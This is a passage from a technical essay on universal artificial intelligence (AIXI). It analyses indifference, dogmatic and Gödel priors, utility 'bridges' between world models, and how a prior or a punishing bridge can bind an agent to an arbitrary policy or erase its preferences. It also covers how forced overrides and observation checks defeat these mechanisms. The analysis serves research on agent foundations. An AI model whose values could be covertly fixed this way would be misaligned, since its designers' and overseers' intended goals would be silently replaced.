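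| Rotation of bridge 223 | Old cells that new cells 1 to 5 go to | Utility of new cells 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| by 0 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| by 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| by 2 | 3, 4, 4, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| by 3 | 4, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

Each new cell gets a 1 from exactly one of the four bridges, because the rotations take its destination through every old cell once. The same is true of any other bridge and its rotated versions, including stochastic ones, and of any utility function. Averaging therefore gives every new state s the same translated utility,

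U_avg(s) = W · (U(1) + … + U(n))/n,

where W is the total weight of all the bridges. The agent has no reason to be in one cell rather than another.

This construction doesn't need a finite lifetime. The machine for actions needs a fresh bit at every step because the agent can learn from its rewards how an earlier action was scrambled. In this construction, no sensor reading favours one bridge over another, so the agent never learns anything about the rotation, and one rotation is enough for its whole life.

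Giving every rotation the same weight requires a finite set of old states, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite total. With an infinite row of old states, one could spread the weight evenly over N shifts along the row, but the agent would still not be indifferent. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the averaged values of neighbouring states differ by at most 1/N, and an agent that maximises expected utility acts on differences that small. A machine built for one particular utility function can make the agent indifferent. Suppose every old state has utility 0 or 1, there are infinitely many of each, and a program can pair each 0 with a 1. Then one extra bit that decides whether to swap the two states in each pair gives every new state a utility of ½.

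Averaging on V′ has the same effect as a single bridge that sends every new state to every old state with equal probability. Such a bridge meets de Blanc's requirement that the names of the states make no difference. But it violates his requirement that isomorphic models be matched by an isomorphism, so an agent that replaced its model with an exact copy would lose all its preferences.

Here too, a small asymmetry restores the preferences. If the weights total 1 and the designer moves 1% of the weight to bridge 223, new cell 5 is worth 0.2575 and every other cell is worth 0.2475, so the agent heads for the right end.

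The closest published work to this construction is *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021). It extends a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by its rewards across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The paper allows negative rewards, or punishments, and shows that some universal machines make the measure symmetric about zero. On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of exactly 0, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the version where the rewards have their signs reversed. An agent that uses its rewards can do better, since they help it work out which version it is in. Bridges provide no comparable signal, so every agent is in the same position as one that ignores its rewards.

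*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry conditions on this measure as possible criteria for preferring one universal machine to another. The machine V′ is a reason to choose the symmetries carefully, since the agent's values disappear because V′ treats all the old states alike.

### When the agent picks a single bridge

Selection on V′ leads to a tie instead of indifference, because the bridge with the shortest program shares first place with its rotated versions. If the tied bridges were the four in the table, the tie-breaking rule would decide whether the agent goes to the right end, steps in and out of new cell 4, walks back and forth between new cells 2 and 3, or stays at the left end.

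AIXI may also have to break ties, and Leike and Hutter let it break them in any way, which is reasonable because tied actions have the same expected reward. But the same behavior can score completely differently under tied bridges. An agent that stays at the right end, which is best under the unrotated bridge, scores nothing under any of the other three. So under selection the agent still has a definite goal, but which goal it has depends on an arbitrary rule.

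Selecting the shortest bridge can also produce real indifference, even without a strange machine. If the class contains all computable bridges, the shortest program quite likely sends every new state to the same old state, because it then has only one destination to specify. All the new states then have the same utility, whatever the old utility function was. Anyone who wants to select a bridge by its length therefore has to restrict the class of bridges first.

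### Bridges that match the sensor readings

Observation matching is one such restriction. It excludes a bridge that sends everything to one old state, if the new model has more than one sensor reading. It also limits a bad machine to relabellings that preserve the reading of every old state. In the corridor, this rules out every nonzero rotation, since each moves the end cells. The only remaining relabelling that changes anything swaps old cells 2 and 3.

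Suppose a machine reads one extra bit that decides whether to make this swap. The eight observation-matching bridges then fall into four pairs of equal weight: 222 with 333, 223 with 332, 232 with 323, and 233 with 322. Within each pair, every middle cell of the new corridor goes to old cell 2 under one bridge and to old cell 3 under the other. If the weights total 1, the averaged utilities of new cells 1 to 5 are

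U(1), ½(U(2) + U(3)), ½(U(2) + U(3)), ½(U(2) + U(3)), U(4).

The translation recovers the values of the end cells, so an agent that wants to be at the right end still gets utilities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and behaves sensibly. If the goal is old cell 2, the utilities are 0, ½, ½, ½, 0, so the agent has no preference among the middle cells and only tries to stay away from the ends. It had no such aversion in the old corridor, where walking between cells 1 and 2 scored at every second step, just like walking between cells 2 and 3. In the new corridor, walking between cells 1 and 2 brings an average of ¼ per step, while walking among the middle cells brings ½.

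More generally, suppose that each state has a fixed sensor reading and that only finitely many old states share any one reading. A machine that gives equal weight to every way of relabelling old states with the same reading then gives each new state the average utility of the old states that share its reading. The translated utility therefore depends only on the sensor reading, which is close to the design de Blanc wanted to avoid, where the agent values its percepts instead of the world behind them. The damage depends on how well the sensor distinguishes old states, since there would be nothing to relabel if each had its own reading, and the agent would be completely indifferent again if they all had the same one.

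Observation matching doesn't make selection safe either. Bridges 222 and 333 probably have the shortest programs of the eight, because they need no rule for dividing up the middle cells. On an ordinary machine, the program for 333 could be one or two bits shorter than the one for 222, which would leave an agent that wants to be in old cell 2 indifferent again.

A stricter test would also compare the effects of actions, as de Blanc's sum does. Swapping old cells 2 and 3 doesn't preserve these effects, because a move left from cell 2 reaches the left end and a move left from cell 3 doesn't. The only relabelling of the corridor that preserves both the readings and the effects of moving left and right is the one that leaves every cell unchanged, so a machine limited to such relabellings can't scramble the cells. Other models do allow such swaps. If an old model contains two rooms with the same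 readings and the same moves, and the agent's goal is to be in a particular one of them, a machine can still swap the rooms and make them equally valuable.

### A prior that stops the agent from acting

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds another bad prior, called the Gödel prior. It works against AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXItl considers only programs up to a fixed length and gives each a fixed amount of computing time per step. Each program outputs a proposed action and an estimate of its own policy's value. The estimate could be any number, so AIXItl accepts only programs for which there is a proof, also of limited length, that the estimate never exceeds the policy's true expected value. At each step, it follows the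 accepted program with the highest estimate.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter argues that, given enough time, programs with such proofs can get as close as one likes to the optimal value. Leike shows that on some universal machines no such programs exist.

Suppose the proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. Let q be a program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, q never halts. But Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic can't prove that q never halts.

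Leike's machine U′ works like an ordinary machine U, except that at step k it first runs q for k steps. If q has halted by then, U′ outputs a stated value of 2, which is too high because no true value exceeds 1. Since q never halts, U′ always gives the same output as U. Every program also keeps its length, so AIXI itself would behave as before.

The proofs, however, are no longer available. Peano arithmetic can prove that if q halts, every program will at some point output a value that is too high. A proof that some program never does so would then prove that q never halts, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. This excludes even a program that always outputs a value of zero, so AIXItl accepts no programs and has no action to take. For any particular k, running q for k steps is enough to prove that U and U′ agree at step k, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that they agree for all k.

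Stronger axioms could prove that this q never halts, but then one can build a new q that searches for contradictions in the stronger system. Leike notes that the result holds for every formal system that can't prove its own consistency. He proposes doing without proofs, because a procedure that keeps improving its answer can approximate AIXI to within any fixed margin.

An agent could get stuck in the same way if it had to prove, before using a bridge, that the bridge matches the sensor reading of every new state, and there were infinitely many new states. A machine for bridges could run q for k steps before printing the destination of new state k and, if q had halted, print an old state with the wrong reading. No bridge would actually change, but a proof that any of them always matches would again prove that q never halts. The agent would have no approved bridge, so it would have no utilities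 for the states of its new model.

This would not work in the corridor, which has only five new cells. A proof can show that q does not halt within five steps and then check each of the five destinations. In a very large finite model, such a proof could be too long for an agent that limits proof length, as AIXItl does.

The agent could also avoid the problem by checking each new state only when its plans involve that state. The check compares two sensor readings and always finishes. AIXItl has no equally simple check, because no finite computation gives the exact value of a policy under the universal mixture. For bridges, the danger comes from requiring a general proof, which neither selection nor averaging needs.

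## Can a universal prior bind the agent to an arbitrary policy or translation?

The indifference prior removes all of an agent's preferences. Leike and Hutter's other bad prior, the dogmatic prior, gives the agent an overriding preference to keep following a policy that somebody has chosen for it. This can be almost any policy, however foolish. A prior over bridges can also be dogmatic, without needing the threat that makes AIXI obey.

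### The threat of hell

Let π be any computable policy, such as "always take action 0", and let ξ be any universal mixture. Leike and Hutter build an environment ν_π that gives each percept the same probability as ξ does while the agent follows π. Once the agent takes an action that departs from π, ν_π gives an observation of 0 and a reward of 0 at that step and every later one, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call this hell. A program can approximate the probabilities of ξ from below and compute what π prescribes, so it can also approximate the probabilities of ν_π from below, and ν_π therefore belongs to the class of environments.

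Now take a small number ε above zero and mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ν_π + (ε/2)ξ.

By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from now on, divided by the total discount weight of the remaining steps, so it lies between 0 and 1. For example, a policy that is certain to bring a reward of 0.3 at every step has a value of 0.3. Let V(π) be the value under ξ of following π from the present history onwards. By the theorem, if the agent has followed π so far and V(π) is greater than ε, then the only optimal action under ξ′ is the one π prescribes.

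The proof begins with what the agent believes. It has followed π, so ν_π and ξ gave the same probability, p, to everything it has seen. By Bayes' rule, the share of its belief that goes to ν_π is

½p / (½p + (ε/2)p) = 1/(1 + ε).

Because p cancels, the share is the same at every step, whatever the percepts were, and the remaining ε/(1 + ε) always goes to ξ.

Next, compare staying with leaving. If the agent follows π for good, ν_π and ξ also agree about the future, so this is worth V(π), which is more than ε. If the agent departs, it gets nothing in ν_π, and at most 1 in ξ. Departing is therefore worth at most

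1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. The action π prescribes beats every other action, and that completes the proof.

With ε = 0.01, the agent's belief in ν_π stays at about 99%, and it expects a value of at most 0.0099 from departing from π. If it expects π to bring an average reward of 0.02 per step, it will keep following π, even if some other policy would bring a reward of 1 at every step.

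A longer life helped the agent with the two levers because it could go back to the left lever after one bad pull. Trying the other lever risked only a fixed loss, while the possible gain grew with the number of steps. A longer life doesn't help here because hell is permanent, so the possible loss grows as fast as the possible gain.

The agent can break out if it comes to expect almost no reward from following π, because then it has little to lose. Withholding rewards can free the agent this way, but it has to be done very consistently. As a rough illustration, suppose that rewards are either 0 or 1 and that the mixture estimates the chance of a reward by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 100 steps without a reward, following π is worth 1/102, or about 0.0098, and the agent may stop following it. If the agent instead receives a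 reward at step 101, the estimate rises to 2/103, or about 0.019, and it takes about a hundred more steps without a reward to bring it back down.

### Which policies can hold AIXI

V(π) might fall to ε or below after some histories, and the theorem does not cover those cases. Leike and Hutter close this gap with a corollary. For any computable policy π and any margin, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value differs from π's by less than that margin in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

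The proof uses discounting. Suppose each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, and the margin is 0.01. The steps after the first 459 then carry less than 1% of the total weight, so AIXI only needs to copy π for 459 steps. After any history, π has some positive value under ξ, because ξ includes an environment that produces exactly this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so there are finitely many histories of up to 459 steps, and there is a smallest value among them. If ε is below that value, the agent has no reason to deviate from π during those steps.

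An agent with a finite lifetime needs no margin. For any policy π, there is a universal mixture that makes π's action the only optimal one at every step of the agent's life, provided the agent has followed π so far. π need not be computable, because a finite table can list everything it prescribes over a finite lifetime. This dogmatic construction uses a different prior for each policy, whereas the indifference prior is a single prior that makes all policies optimal.

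Leike and Hutter apply this to some easy tasks. In one, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which averages 1/3 per step, while guessing by coin toss averages 1/2. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms, each with its own chance of a reward. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm that ever gives a reward. If the left arm gives a reward 5% of the time and the right arm 95%, an agent with ε = 0.01 can pull the left arm forever. In a Markov decision process, where the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, AIXI can get stuck in any loop with some expected reward.

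*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a past conjecture that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in every computable environment. It cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why this fails.

### Does a horizon of one step help?

Leike and Hutter allow one exception, an agent with a constant horizon of 1, which succeeds at predicting sequences. They explain that it is so hedonistic "that no threat of hell can deter it," since it always cares only about its next reward.

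The success follows from a result in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which shows that AIXI with this horizon makes at most a constant times 2^K errors when it predicts a sequence that a K-bit program computes. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one of the programs short enough to have misled the agent, and there are only about 2^K of those. The bound is very weak, since 2^K is about 10^30 for a 100-bit program. Solomonoff's predictor, if it always predicts the more likely bit, gets at most about 100 bits wrong, apart from a constant, because every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs by weight. Hutter suspects that the true number for AIXI is closer to a multiple of K, but he could not prove it. But the bound is finite, so no dogmatic prior can make this agent get two bits in three wrong forever.

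The explanation doesn't fit the proof, though. In ν_π, hell begins at once, because the action that departs from π already gets reward 0. An agent that cares only about its next reward can therefore lose that reward by departing, and the proof works for this agent if "value" is replaced with "next reward". With ε = 0.01, departing is worth at most 0.0099 to the agent, and following π is worth the probability that π's next action brings a reward.

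The agent departs from the prediction policy π because π's mistakes become predictable. Both the sequence and π are computable, so the mixture learns which bits π gets wrong. Before the next such bit, it gives π's prediction almost no chance of a reward, so V(π) for that one step drops below ε and the theorem no longer applies. Suppose that π's prediction has a 0.001 chance of a reward and that ξ gives the opposite prediction a chance of 0.9. Departing is then worth 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009, which is more than 0.001, so the agent departs. It gets a reward of 1, which was impossible under ν_π, so ν_π is ruled out and its threat no longer affects the agent. An agent with a long horizon stays with π at the same step because it also counts the later bits that π will get right, which make staying worth about 1/3.

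In the bandit example, the left arm has a 5% chance of a reward at every pull, so staying never becomes nearly worthless. An agent with a horizon of 1 always values staying at about 0.05 and never tries the right arm. A short horizon therefore frees the agent from a policy only if the agent can see that the policy's next action is nearly worthless.

In his thesis, Leike makes a related point about ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent always returns to where it started, whatever it does. No punishment can last forever in such an environment, but one can outlast a bounded horizon, and Leike notes that an agent with a bounded horizon can still get locked into a dogmatic prior. If the agent's prior covers only environments of this kind and its horizon grows without limit, the agent learns to act optimally, because the time it spends exploring becomes a vanishing fraction of its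 horizon.

### A dogmatic bridge needs no threat

The simplest dogmatic prior over bridges follows at once from the mixing lemma, although it doesn't seem to have appeared in print. Choose any bridge φ₀ in the class and take q = ε and q′ = 1 − ε. Averaging then gives

U′_avg(s) = (1 − ε) · U_φ₀(s) + ε · U_avg(s).

If the old utilities lie between 0 and 1, then at every new state s, U′_avg(s) differs from U_φ₀(s) by ε times the gap between U_avg(s) and U_φ₀(s), and so by at most ε. Judged by φ₀ alone, the policy the agent chooses falls short of the best one by at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.0101 when ε is 0.01. Under selection, the agent uses φ₀ whenever ε is below ½, since no other bridge can then have as much weight.

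All this holds whatever the agent observes. Leike and Hutter need the threat of hell because an agent that tried other actions would learn their results. But an agent with a dogmatic bridge can try every action without shifting the weights on rival bridges, because those bridges all predict the same readings.

In the corridor, take old cell 2 as the goal again and start from equal weights on the eight observation-matching bridges. One designer moves 99% of the weight to bridge 223. Another moves 99% to bridge 332, which sends each middle cell of the new corridor to the opposite old cell:

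| | 99% on bridge 223 | 99% on bridge 332 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of new cells 1 to 5 | 0, 0.995, 0.995, 0.005, 0 | 0, 0.005, 0.005, 0.995, 0 |
| Best behaviour over a long life | Walk between new cells 2 and 3 | Walk between new cells 3 and 4 |
| Average utility per step | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Average for the same walk under the other prior | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Even if both agents visit every cell a thousand times and agree about every reading, the second will still regard the first's walk as almost worthless.

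The choice of the class of bridges limits how much harm a dogma can do. If the goal is the right end, all eight bridges give the same utilities, so it doesn't matter which one the designer favours. If the class contains only 223 and 233, the two that keep the cells in order and use both old middle cells, the bridges differ only in how they translate new cell 3. With old cell 2 as the goal and 1% of the weight spread equally over the two bridges, a 223 dogma gives utilities of 0, 1, 0.995, 0, 0 and a 233 dogma gives 0, 1, 0.005, 0, 0. Both agents do best by walking between new cells 2 and 3. If old cell 1 were also worth ½, they would act differently, as the agents on machines A and B did.

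A bridge that depends only on the current state also can't impose every policy. Suppose the policy is a patrol, with the agent walking from one end of the corridor to the other and back forever. The agent moves right through new cell 3 on the way out and left through it on the way back. If utilities depend only on the cell and each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the cell alone determines the value of each action. Moving right from cell 3 therefore can't be strictly better than moving left on one visit and strictly worse on the next. At most, such a bridge can make the patrol tie with other policies for first place.

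### A bridge that punishes disobedience

Some descriptions depend on the past. Two paintings could be exactly alike today, yet only one would be an original, because of who painted it. A bridge from a new model to an old one that includes "original paintings" may therefore need whole histories of the new model as input. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) provides a precedent for values of this kind. It generalises AIXI so that its utility function can assign a number to each possible history of interaction.

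Let φ(o | h) be the probability that a bridge φ assigns to old state o after history h of the new model. At each step the agent receives the translated utility of its history so far, and it discounts these utilities as AIXI discounts rewards. Suppose the agent knows the new model perfectly, old utilities lie between 0 and 1, and some old state has utility 0.

With these assumptions, Leike and Hutter's proof carries over from environments to bridges. Start with a universal prior over bridges whose weights total 1. If bridges may be stochastic, the weighted average of all of them is itself a bridge. The punishing bridge, φ_π, reads a history in the same way as this average if the agent has followed π throughout. It reads every other history as the worst old state, the one with utility 0. Give φ_π a weight of ½, and multiply the original weights by ε/2. Once the weights are scaled to total 1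 again, the translated utility is

U′(h) = U_avg(h) if h follows π, and

U′(h) = ε/(1 + ε) · U_avg(h) if h has departed from π.

Let V(π) be the value of following π when the utilities come from U_avg. Following π is still worth V(π) under the new prior, and departing from it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If V(π) is greater than ε, then π's action is again the only optimal one. This argument is shorter than the original because the weights of bridges never change, so there is no posterior to compute.

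The average of all computable bridges may not be computable, so φ_π may fall outside the class. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem for environments by requiring only that a program can approximate the probabilities from below, and the class of bridges could be defined in the same way. A version of the proof in Leike's thesis avoids the problem altogether by giving each environment its own twin, which behaves like the original while the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell as soon as it departs from π. Leike then moves a fraction 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin. The same can be done for bridges, and when π and a bridge are computable, so is the bridge's twin. The utility of a history that has departed from π is then ε · U_avg(h), so departing is worth at most ε, which is still less than V(π). The twin of a deterministic bridge is also deterministic, so this version needs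 bridges that can read histories but doesn't need stochastic ones.

In the corridor, suppose old cell 2 is the goal, π is the patrol, and U_avg gives the new cells 0, ½, ½, ½, 0. Six of the eight moves in a full round of the patrol end in a middle cell, so the average is 3/8 per step. Without the punishing bridge, the agent would do better by staying among the middle cells, for ½ per step. With the punishing bridge and ε = 0.01, a middle cell is worth only about 0.005 once the agent has left the patrol. The agent therefore patrols forever and visits both ends of the corridor in every round, although no observation-matching bridge gives either end any value.

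This agent knows that its world has five cells and what every action does. A dogmatic prior could not make an AIXI that knew its environment this well follow a bad policy, because the prior relies on AIXI's uncertainty about what would happen if it departed from that policy.

### What defeats the punishing bridge

A punishing bridge has to distinguish obedient histories from disobedient ones. In the corridor, an agent in new cell 3 is in the same state whether or not it has kept to its patrol, so a bridge that takes only the current state as input can't punish it for departing. This defence depends on the model, however. If the corridor floor kept the agent's footprints, the current state would include a record of its route, and a bridge could use that record to punish it. A detailed physical model is likely to contain many such traces.

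Observation matching is another possible defence, because it requires the worst old state to have the same reading as the one the agent gets. It doesn't prevent the punishment when old cell 2 is the goal, since the punishing bridge can map every middle cell to old cell 3 after a departure, as bridge 333 does, and the two ends are worthless anyway. But the punishment fails when the goal is the right end, because the reading "right end" can only mean old cell 4, which has a utility of 1. An agent that leaves π can walk there in at most four moves and collect full utility under every bridge in the class.

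Most cases will lie somewhere between these two. For each reading, take the lowest utility of any old state that has that reading. No observation-matching bridge can push the agent's utility below this floor. Let M be the highest discounted average of these floors that the agent can secure by departing from π now. In the version with twins, departing is worth at most

(1 − ε)M + ε,

and the threat holds the agent to π as long as V(π) is greater than this. If V(π) is less than (1 − ε)M, the agent does better by leaving at once than by following π for ever. When M is 0, the result is the same as without observation matching. When M is close to 1, the threat can hold the agent only to policies that are nearly perfect already.

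A test of how actions change the state, in the spirit of de Blanc's sum, would detect the punishing bridge in the corridor even when old cell 2 is the goal. After a departure, this bridge maps new cell 2 to old cell 3. If the agent then moves left, it arrives at the left end, but in the old model a move left from old cell 3 leads to old cell 2. To pass the test, the bridge would need an old model in which the agent's actions can bring about some invisible condition that makes everything worthless from then on. An old model that included sin and damnation might meet this requirement.

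### After a forced departure

If someone overrides AIXI's actions and makes it depart from π once, this can be enough to destroy the dogma. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, defines a hypothesis as falsified when something happens to which it gave zero probability. After a departure, ν_π gives zero probability to every percept except an observation of 0 with a reward of 0. A single percept of any other kind reduces the agent's belief in ν_π from 99% to zero, and the agent goes back to relying on ξ.

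The agent still can't rule out every hell, since ξ contains environments in which hell begins a little later or follows some other action. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) observes that an agent with such an open-minded prior can never rule out that an event it hasn't yet seen will bring the lowest possible reward from then on, and treats this caution as key to safety. The dogmatic prior instead puts nearly all its weight on one such threat, that any departure from a single policy leads to hell.

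A forced departure doesn't refute the punishing bridge. The agent gets the readings it expected, and every bridge gave them the same probability, so φ_π keeps its 99% of the weight. The agent is now almost certain that it will be in the worst old state for ever, and no reading can correct it. But since φ_π gives every disobedient history the same utility, it no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer any action, and the remaining 1% of the weight determines what the agent does. In the corridor, the agent gives up the patrol and stays among the middle cells. A forced departure also frees AIXI to act differently, but AIXI, unlike this agent, learns that the threat was empty.

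A different bridge can bind the agent to π even after any number of forced departures. It maps a history to the best old state, with utility 1, if the latest action was the one π prescribes, and to the worst old state otherwise. Suppose this bridge has 99.9% of the weight and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, so that the next step counts for 1% of the total for all remaining steps. Disobeying once then loses the agent 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The other bridges have a combined weight of 0.001, so they can make up for at most about a tenth of that loss. This is true after every history, so the agent returns to π as soon as it regains control of its actions.

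Leike and Hutter could not have used such a simple construction for AIXI. The first smaller reward would refute an environment that gave a reward of 1 for every obedient step, so ν_π has to copy ξ as long as the agent obeys. A bridge doesn't need to copy ξ, because it implies nothing about rewards or readings. Observation matching still restricts the bridge, because the best and worst old states it uses must then match the agent's current reading. At either end of the corridor, only one old cell has the right reading, so the bridge has to give that cell's utility whether or not the agent obeyed.

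## Does agreement across all environments or all bridges give any guidance?

The bad priors described so far all work by moving weight from some hypotheses to others. Anyone who distrusts the weights could try to rely only on comparisons that hold under every hypothesis. One policy dominates another in a class of environments if it does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal in that class.

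Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls this a natural demand to make of a policy when the true environment is unknown. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report that decision theorists essentially agree on discarding dominated options, provided that finding them takes no effort. They add that there is no single best way to choose among the options that remain. The value of the test therefore depends on how much it rules out.

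### Why AIXI is Pareto optimal

Hutter's proof that AIXI passes the test is short. Suppose some policy π did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one. Every environment has a positive weight, so π would also do better on the weighted average:

Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν(π) > Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν(AIXI),

where V_ν is a policy's value in environment ν. But the weighted average is a policy's value under the universal mixture, and AIXI is by definition a policy that makes this as large as possible. So there can be no such π.

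The proof requires only that the weights be positive, so AIXI is Pareto optimal on every universal machine. This generality makes the property suspect as well as appealing, because an AIXI with a dogmatic prior is also Pareto optimal, even if it spends its whole life on a lever that gives a reward 5% of the time.

In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter calls Pareto optimality "sort of a minimal demand" and relates it to admissible estimators in statistics. He points out that every positive weighting satisfies it, so it can't guide the choice of weights. He also mentions that every algorithm is Pareto optimal for search and optimisation problems. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal too.

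### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

The earlier two-lever example shows how a large class of environments can keep a bad policy from being dominated. The left lever always gives 0.6, and the right lever gives either 0.9 every time or 0 every time. A stubborn agent pulls the right lever for all 1,000 steps. A flexible agent also starts with the right lever but switches permanently to the left one if the first pull gives 0. If the right lever gives 0.9, both agents collect 900. If it gives 0, the flexible agent collects 599.4 and the stubborn one collects nothing. If the class contains only these two environments, the flexible policy dominates the stubborn one.

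The flexible policy no longer dominates once all computable environments are allowed. In one of them, the first pull of the right lever gives no reward. After that, an agent that pulls the right lever again gets a reward of 1 at every remaining step, and an agent that does anything else gets 0 forever. The stubborn agent collects 999 in this environment, and the flexible agent collects nothing.

Leike and Hutter turn this into a general proof. Let π be any policy, and suppose that a rival dominates it. The rival does better than π in some environment, so the two policies must take different actions after some history that both can produce, at a step k when rewards still count. They build an environment μ that reproduces the percepts of that history with certainty. If the agent then takes π's action, μ gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it gives 0 forever. Both policies collect the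 same rewards in μ before step k. From then on only π is rewarded, so it is ahead by the total discount weight of step k and all later steps. The rival therefore does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption that it dominates π.

The environment μ belongs to the class even if no program can compute π, because a program for μ only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", because for any policy and any rival, there is one in which the policy earns more reward. They also note that μ has finitely many hidden states, so the test fails even in classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments. In his thesis, Leike extends the proof to policies that choose their actions at random. In that version, μ rewards an action that π is more likely to take than the rival is.

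For an agent with a finite lifetime, the proof is even shorter. The indifference prior makes every policy optimal and gives every environment a positive weight. Any policy that is optimal under positive weights is Pareto optimal, by Hutter's argument, so every policy is Pareto optimal.

### Scoring policies by a weighted average

If plain dominance rules out nothing, one could weigh losses in some environments against gains in others. Hutter calls a policy balanced Pareto optimal if no other policy has a higher weighted average. The weights then determine how large a gain in one environment offsets a loss in another. Compared with AIXI, a policy that loses 0.001 only in an environment of weight 1/2 can gain at most 0.512 in an environment of weight 1/1024.

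Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same average to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they set out to find a formal measure that could apply to any agent, and their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In Leike and Hutter's version, the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V_ν(π),

which is the value of π under the universal mixture at the start of its life. AIXI has the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike proves that having the highest score and being balanced Pareto optimal are the same thing.

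Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains an environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. The lowest score belongs to a policy chosen to minimise rewards. Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the lowest and highest scores, since they can store the right actions for the first k steps, and discounting makes the later steps unimportant if k is large.

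Leike and Hutter show that these scores depend almost entirely on the machine. They first show that an AIXI built on one machine can score within any chosen margin of the minimum on another. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum on the second machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior for that policy will imitate it closely enough to earn nearly the same value in every environment, and so nearly the same score.

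Keeping the agent fixed and changing the measure is even easier. Let ν be an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If the measure gives ν 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

They also prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score within any chosen margin of the maximum on a suitable machine. Their proof again uses the dogmatic prior, under which the maximum itself may be low. A simpler way to give a policy π a high score is to put 99% of the weight on an environment that gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent follows π and 0 from the first time it departs from π. Then π scores at least 0.99, and no policy can reach 1. If an agent following π received a reward below 1, that would rule out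 this environment, but π's score would not change, because intelligence scores depend only on expectations at the start of the agent's life.

Hutter did argue for the weights 2^(−K(ν)), which give the best guarantees for prediction, up to an additive constant, among weightings that themselves have short programs. He admits that this is partly a "bootstrap argument", since it already uses simplicity to limit the class of environments. The guarantees are also for predictors, which can recover from a poor prior in a way that AIXI can't.

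Dominitz and Manski object to any weighting by simplicity. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true one, and they point out that people differ enormously in what they call simple. Leike and Hutter's results make this second objection much more serious. Each universal machine gives its own measure of simplicity, and an agent can be nearly perfect under one measure and nearly as bad as possible under another.

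### Dominance among bridges

A similar test applies to bridges. One policy dominates another in a class of bridges if it does at least as well under every bridge in the class and better under at least one. Hutter's proof still works because the averaged utility is also a weighted sum. With averaging, an agent that maximises the translated utility is therefore Pareto optimal for any universal prior over bridges. Selection doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. If the shortest bridge makes all new states equally good, the agent may follow any policy, including a dominated one.

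If the class contains all computable bridges, however, every policy is Pareto optimal. This doesn't seem to have been published, but it takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the agent knows its new model perfectly, and suppose the old utility function takes the values 0 and 1. Let d_π(s) be the share of its discounted time that the agent can expect to spend in new state s if it follows π. These shares add up to 1, and the value of π under a deterministic bridge φ is

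V_φ(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) · U(φ(s)).

If a rival policy has the same shares as π, the two have the same value under every bridge, so neither dominates the other. If the shares differ, π spends more time than the rival in some state s, because both sets of shares add up to 1. Some bridge sends s to an old state with utility 1 and every other new state to an old state with utility 0. Under this bridge, the value of π is d_π(s), which is more than the rival's value, so the rival doesn't dominate π. The bridge is computable because it only has to check whether a state is s. The same argument works for any utility function on the old states that takes at least two different values.

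This result is in one respect worse than the one for environments. An agent that knew its environment would have only that one to consider, so only optimal policies would pass the test. But the test for bridges rules out nothing even though the proof assumes that the agent knows everything about the new world.

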